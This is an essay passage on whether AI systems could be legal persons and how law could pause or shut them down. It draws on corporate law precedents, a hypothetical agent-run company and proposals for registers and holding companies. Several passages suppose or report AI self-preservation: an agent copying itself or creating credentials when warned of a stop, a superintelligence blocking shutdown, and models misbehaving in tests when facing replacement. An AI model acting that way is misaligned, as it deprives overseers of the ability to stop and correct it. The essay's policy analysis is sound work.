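- Realists think that a company exists independently of the law, which only recognises it. If the same were true of a machine, the state would need a better reason to end it than having changed its mind.

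Legislators and judges mostly follow the second approach. Chesterman quotes the philosopher John Dewey's remark that "person" signifies "what law makes it signify".

The law can also grant the rights and duties of a person separately. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights but no obligations. American companies can own property, make contracts and commit crimes, but they have no right against self-incrimination. Children can inherit a house years before they may sell it. A legislature could therefore grant a machine only some of the items listed below.

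| What the law might grant a machine | Existing example | Effect on a kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to pay for damage | Company | None, but someone must manage its money while it is off |
| Ownership of property | Company, child | The person who stops it can't simply keep its money |
| The right to sue | Company, or a river acting through guardians | Somebody could ask a court to lift the stop |
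| A hearing before a stop | Company facing dissolution by a court | Delay, unless the law makes an exception for emergencies |
| A right to go on existing | Human being | An obstacle to deletion, though perhaps not to a pause |

Only the last two rows pose much of a problem for an emergency stop. A legislature that created electronic persons to compensate accident victims could leave both out.

### How the law stops the persons it already has

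Courts and agencies regularly stop companies, which are legal persons. The table shows the usual rules in the United States, though details vary by state and industry.

| Measure | What it stops | Notice and hearing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | One activity, such as selling a product | A judge can act without notice if waiting would cause irreparable harm, normally for up to 14 days at first; a longer order needs notice and a hearing | A company can appeal against the longer order while the case continues |
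| Loss of a licence | A regulated business, such as an airline | A federal agency normally gives written notice and a chance to comply, but not if the breach was wilful or safety requires immediate action | Usually within the agency, then in court |
| Asset freeze in a fraud case | Payments and transfers | Often no notice, because the owner could move the money; a hearing follows | The owner can ask the judge to release money, and can appeal against a longer freeze |
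| Dissolution by a court | New business, and eventually the company's existence | Notice and a hearing come first | A company can appeal, and stays in being to pay debts and finish lawsuits |

The asset freeze is the closest precedent for stopping an AI agent. A judge hears only one side, in private, because a warning would let a dishonest owner empty the account. An agent warned that it was about to be stopped could likewise use the time to copy itself or create new credentials.

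Dissolution comes last because it is hard to undo, but a lesser measure can have the same effect. In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, gave up auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005. Andersen was still a legal person, but almost nothing was left of its business, and winning the appeal didn't bring its clients back. Anyone designing an appeal against an AI stop should therefore ask whether the system could still resume work if it won.

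The state can also lawfully detain human beings. Police can arrest a suspect on the street without a hearing, and in the United States a judge must normally review an arrest without a warrant within 48 hours. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) gives quarantine, involuntary commitment to a hospital and detention before trial as further examples. People detained in these ways keep their legal personality, and most of them haven't been convicted of anything.

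### Does being a person rule out a stop?

The argument that a legal person couldn't be switched off fails if the machine's legal personality is like a company's, or if the machine is only paused. It assumes that the machine is a legal person, that the law protects a legal person's existence, and that switching the machine off ends its existence. But the law doesn't protect the existence of companies, which are also legal persons, and a paused machine still exists.

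Alexander and Simon distinguish persons that the state creates, such as companies, from natural persons, whose status the state only recognises. They argue that the first kind raises no off-switch problem, because a state may dissolve a company at its discretion. This is broadly correct, but dissolving a company can be harder than "discretion" suggests. In 1819 the US Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting Dartmouth College's charter, which the court treated as a contract. States responded by reserving the power to change new charters. A law creating electronic persons should likewise reserve the power to suspend or dissolve them, and specify who may use it and on what grounds.

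A machine that the law recognised as a natural person would be a harder case. Alexander and Simon assume that it would have a right to continuity of existence, much like a human right to life, but they still conclude that the law would allow a compulsory off switch. A pause that saves the system's weights and current state takes away its freedom to act without ending its existence, and courts restrict people's freedom whenever public safety justifies it. Courts would weigh the restriction against people's right to protection from serious harm, and would ask whether it was proportionate to the danger.

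When a stop is reversible, allowing it first and holding a hearing soon afterward is clearly better than requiring the hearing first. Suppose an agent takes one harmful action every ten seconds and a court needs two days to arrange a hearing. If the law required the hearing before any stop, the agent could take 17,280 more harmful actions in the meantime (2 × 86,400 ÷ 10). If the law allowed the stop first and required the hearing within two days, the agent would lose two days of work if the stop was a mistake.

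Unlike a detained person, a paused machine cannot call a lawyer or do anything else, so someone such as a court-appointed advocate would have to speak for it at the hearing. The advocate might need to question the system, which would require engineers to run it briefly without its tools or network access. Without that questioning, the hearing would depend on evidence from the people who ordered the stop.

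Another problem is deciding which object is the person. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model at once. If the set of weights is the person, shutting down one copy takes away very little. If each running copy is a person, a developer could end thousands of persons by shutting down a service at night. Alexander and Simon think that persistent identity should be one of the criteria for natural personality, and that today's language models don't meet the criteria. A robot with all its memory and computing in its own body, and no backup, would be easier to identify. Pausing that robot would be simple, but destroying its body would destroy the only copy.

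### A company run by an AI agent

For now, a machine is more likely to acquire some of a person's powers by running a company. Chesterman describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern in which a human would set up a limited liability company under US law, add an AI system as a member, and resign. Chesterman considers this a somewhat tortured reading of the law. The company may also not last long, because a uniform law that many states have adopted normally dissolves such a company after 90 consecutive days without a member, and a court might not count the AI system as one.

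Suppose a founder, Maria, sets up a company that buys and resells machine parts, writes legally binding rules that make it follow an AI agent's decisions, and leaves. Only the company is a legal person. It has $250,000 in cash and stock and owes suppliers $400,000. The agent then begins billing customers for parts that don't exist.

The model's developer could refuse to process the agent's requests. That would end the false invoices, unless the agent's program switched to another supplier's model. The company would still exist, own its stock and owe its debts. Its rent would still be due every month, with nobody to decide whether to pay it. If a customer sued, nobody would be there to hire a lawyer, and US courts generally don't let a company appear without one, so the customer would probably win by default.

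Alternatively, a court could dissolve the company and leave the agent running. The order would change the company's entry in a state register, which does not control the server. The agent could keep sending invoices in the company's name as long as its passwords worked and somebody paid for its computing.

| Question | The developer stops the model | A court dissolves the company |
|---|---|---|
| What continues? | The company, with its property, debts and contracts | The agent, until someone closes its program and revokes its credentials |
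| Who receives court papers? | The representative whom state law requires the company to name for this purpose | The same representative, or whoever the court puts in charge of closing the company |
| Who answers for existing debts? | The company, up to what it owns | The company, up to what it owns, before it ceases to exist |
| Who answers for harm the agent does afterwards? | Nobody needs to, if it has really stopped | Possibly the people who kept it running, but the law is unclear |
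| Who may appeal? | The company, against a government order; if the developer acted on its own, the company could only sue under its contract | The company, through whoever the court allows to speak for it |

The agent can't appeal in either case, because it has no legal standing of its own. The court could solve the practical problem by appointing a receiver, a person who takes control of the company's property. If the receiver's work cost $30,000, the suppliers would share the remaining $220,000 and get 55 cents for each dollar they were owed. Maria would normally owe nothing, but a court might make her pay if she had set up the company to commit fraud or had deliberately left it without enough money to pay its debts.

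If the law made the agent itself a person, these answers would not change much. Creditors could claim only what the agent owned, which might be nothing. The agent would need a human representative to receive legal papers and file appeals while it was paused. The main difference is that the agent could have its own bank account, so dissolving the company would no longer settle who owned the agent's money.

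Two recent proposals would each close one of the gaps in Maria's company. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) places an autonomous AI under a holding company, which takes direct control if the AI's freedom to operate is suspended. Somebody would then still be running the company after the model was stopped. Crimes, security breaches and unexplained departures from the AI's stated purpose trigger suspension automatically, while complaints or a persistent lack of revenue lead to an investigation first. If the experiment ends, the holding company discloses what the AI did, distributes the remaining assets and publishes its reasons.

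*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register in which every agent must have a clear owner, to deal with agents that keep running without one. An agent that had lost its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired, or earlier if it failed to contact a control service on time. Every bank or website in the scheme would then refuse its requests. The required contact is a keep-alive signal with a legal purpose, and like other such signals it would not affect services outside the scheme.

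A court dealing with Maria's company could take the same steps by hand. It could first order the developer and the cloud provider to pause the agent and save its records, then revoke the agent's credentials and put a receiver in charge of the company the same day. The receiver could pay urgent bills from the frozen account. The court could wait to decide whether to dissolve the company or restart the agent until somebody had examined the records.

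### The case against legal personality

Bryson wrote one of the best-known arguments against AI personality, *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), with the law professors Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They conclude that the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account outweighs the doubtful moral interests that the status might protect. A company that makes a dangerous robot would rather have the robot pay damages than pay them itself, but the victims would receive no compensation from a robot that owns nothing.

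States have used a legal person in this way. In 1985 the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court later held that the council was a separate legal person, so its creditors could not make the member governments pay its debts.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, similarly concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He would rather strengthen existing rules by requiring developers to keep their systems traceable, supervise them and have enough money or insurance to pay for harm. He thinks kill switches are reassuring only while machines remain fallible, because a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, might predict and block any attempt to stop it. If he is right,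 refusing to make such a system a legal person would not make it easier to switch off.

The objection about accountability is strong if the machine's legal personality replaces human liability, but weaker if victims can claim against the machine's assets as well as the maker's. Compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament also listed as an option in 2017, could achieve the same result without anyone having to decide what rights the robot had.

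### Limited rights as a safety measure

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want advanced AI systems to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which they argue could make the systems safer. They fear that people and a powerful machine with different goals might each find it worthwhile to strike first. The invented numbers below illustrate the problem. In each cell, the first number is people's gain and the second is the machine's.

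| | Machine keeps the peace | Machine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **People attack** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

For people, attacking could mean permanently shutting down a machine that had done nothing wrong. Each side gets 8 rather than 6 by attacking if the other side does not attack, and 2 rather than 0 if the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 2 each, although they would each have got 6 if neither had attacked.

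If the two sides can trade under contracts that courts enforce, peace becomes more valuable. Suppose trade adds 5 to each side's gain from peace. Keeping the peace with a peaceful partner is then worth 11, which is more than the 8 gained by attacking. Attacking is still better if the other side is about to attack, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

The argument assumes that the machine weighs its future gains and that people still have something it would buy. It does not apply to an agent that pays false invoices because of a bug. If owners could switch a machine off to avoid paying what they owed it, its contracts would be worth little and it would have less reason to cooperate. A law based on this argument would allow an emergency stop and protect the machine's property until it restarted.

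Alexander and Simon describe Salib and Goldstein's proposal as a form of corporate personality, which a state can end. They go further, arguing that the most person-like systems might cooperate reliably only if they had the stronger protection of natural persons. Filing papers to pause a cooperative system might then be safer than switching off a hostile one without any paperwork. Their companion paper develops the game theory, which nobody has tested on a real system. They don't propose rights for current models or recommend building systems that would merit them.

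### Bengio's warning

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers AI rights a serious mistake. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that if AI systems were given rights, people would eventually not be allowed to shut them down. According to Alexander and Simon, others who share this worry include the historian Yuval Harari, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark.

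A statute that gave AI systems no right against being stopped would avoid the most direct version of this danger. But courts can expand rights after a legislature grants them. US courts extended constitutional protections to companies over many decades, and an AI system with money could hire lawyers to seek more. An official might also hesitate to order a stop if she expected a lawsuit, even one she would probably win. In an emergency, a delay of a few hours can matter more than the final judgment.

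Alexander and Simon argue that a system that can't reliably follow moral principles probably wouldn't qualify as a person in the first place. This gives less protection against dangerous systems than it appears to, because officials would have to judge a system before knowing how it would behave in every situation. A system might pass the test and become dangerous a year later, after an update or a new kind of task. The repeated safety reviews they propose would help, but only if the reviewers could order the system paused before the hearing.

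Bengio's warning is therefore a good reason not to grant broad rights now, but it does not mean that every form of personality would prevent a shutdown. A legislature that created a form of legal personality could give people who stop a system in good faith the same protection from lawsuits whether or not the system was a person.

### US states that have ruled it out

One of the options that Chesterman lists is a statute reserving legal personality for human beings and their institutions. At least three US states have passed something close to this:

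| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes AI from the general legal definition of a person |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI |

Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property and forbid them to serve as company directors or managers. If it hasn't passed when the legislature's two-year session ends at the close of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

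The three laws keep a judge from treating an AI system as a person by analogy with a company. They don't clearly prevent an arrangement like Maria's, where the legal person is the company and the agent only makes its decisions. Ohio's ban on AI managers targets that arrangement more directly. None of the three laws requires a kill switch, so an AI system that is legally property in Utah can still be impossible to stop.

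A later legislature could also repeal them. Chesterman's other options include making it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines, coordinating the rules internationally, and letting systems act for humans without becoming persons. The last option would suit most business agents, which need permission to act for somebody but don't need to own anything.

### Whether a system could have interests

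Legal status doesn't always match moral status. Companies are legal persons even though dissolving one causes the company itself no pain, and the law punishes people who torture dogs, which aren't legal persons. Declaring that AI systems aren't legal persons therefore doesn't settle whether switching one off could wrong it.

Many philosophers think the answer depends on sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain or pleasure. Functionalists believe that a mind is a kind of computation, so the right program could have feelings whatever it ran on. Biological naturalists believe that feelings need the biological processes of a living brain. Alexander and Simon report that no indicator of sentience is universally accepted. Chesterman, writing in 2026, sees no evidence of consciousness in any existing system and warns against assuming that a system has experiences because it is eloquent.

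A model's statement that it wants to keep running is weak evidence that it feels anything. Models learn from human writing, in which people often express a wish not to die, and a system with a goal can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no feelings. Public sympathy isn't much better evidence. At a conference that Szollosy describes, the computer scientist Robert Gaizauskas included the sympathy that robots arouse among the possible grounds for giving them rights. His example was hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that somebody destroyed in the United States. People's distress at its destruction was real, but it doesn't show that the robot could feel distress.

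Users' sympathy for a robot still matters when designing its stop button. A care home resident who has grown fond of a companion robot may hesitate to press the button, or may be upset when a nurse does. Parliament's resolution called for special attention to such attachments among children, older people and people with disabilities. A designer could make the robot sit down and close its eyes when it stops, and tell users that it can be restarted.

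If a system did have interests, it would matter whether it was paused or deleted. A being that enjoyed its work would lose some enjoyment during a pause. Deletion would take away everything it might have experienced later. Alexander and Simon cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects two possible arguments for easy deletion: that a system with a backup doesn't have a unique life to lose, and that a creator may end what it created. The first argument seems to justify deleting a spare copy but not the last remaining copy.

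People can build a kill switch before settling these questions. The philosopher Patrick Lin told CNN that if conscious AI with rights is possible, people could install the switch too late. Pausing a system and saving it is a sensible response to the uncertainty, because it takes only a little storage and avoids doing something irreversible to a system that may have interests.

### Pausing and deleting

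Saving the weights isn't always enough to make a stop reversible. A company's purchasing agent also has memory files, a list of unfinished tasks and a record of its recent work. If the deployer deletes those and only the weights remain, it can start a new agent from the same model but can't resume the old one. To keep the old agent resumable, the developer has to keep the weights and the deployer has to keep everything else except the access tokens.

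A company can withdraw a model to save money without deleting it, because storing a model costs far less than running it for customers. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing one copy costs $480 a year.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. Its reasons included the possibility that models have morally relevant interests and the bad behavior of some models in tests when they faced replacement.

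The commitment doesn't require keeping any model in service, so a model can still be shut down immediately. It covers model weights but not the memory of each customer's agent. It is also a company policy, so a court could override it by ordering deletion, and it gives the models no right to enforce it.

An indefinite pause may be hard to tell apart from deletion, because preserved weights are of no use to a system that nobody intends to restart. A law that gave AI systems a right to exist would need to set dates for reviewing each pause and specify who had to justify continuing it. Even without such a right, a review would help an owner whose valuable system had been paused because of a false alarm.

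The strongest reason for deletion is that somebody might steal or release the stored copy. This hardly matters for an ordinary customer-service model, but for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, it could outweigh every reason to keep the weights. A developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the copy, storing it offline and dividing the key among several people, so that none of them can restart the model alone. If that still isn't safe enough, somebody other than the person who pressed the switch should decide whether to delete the copy.
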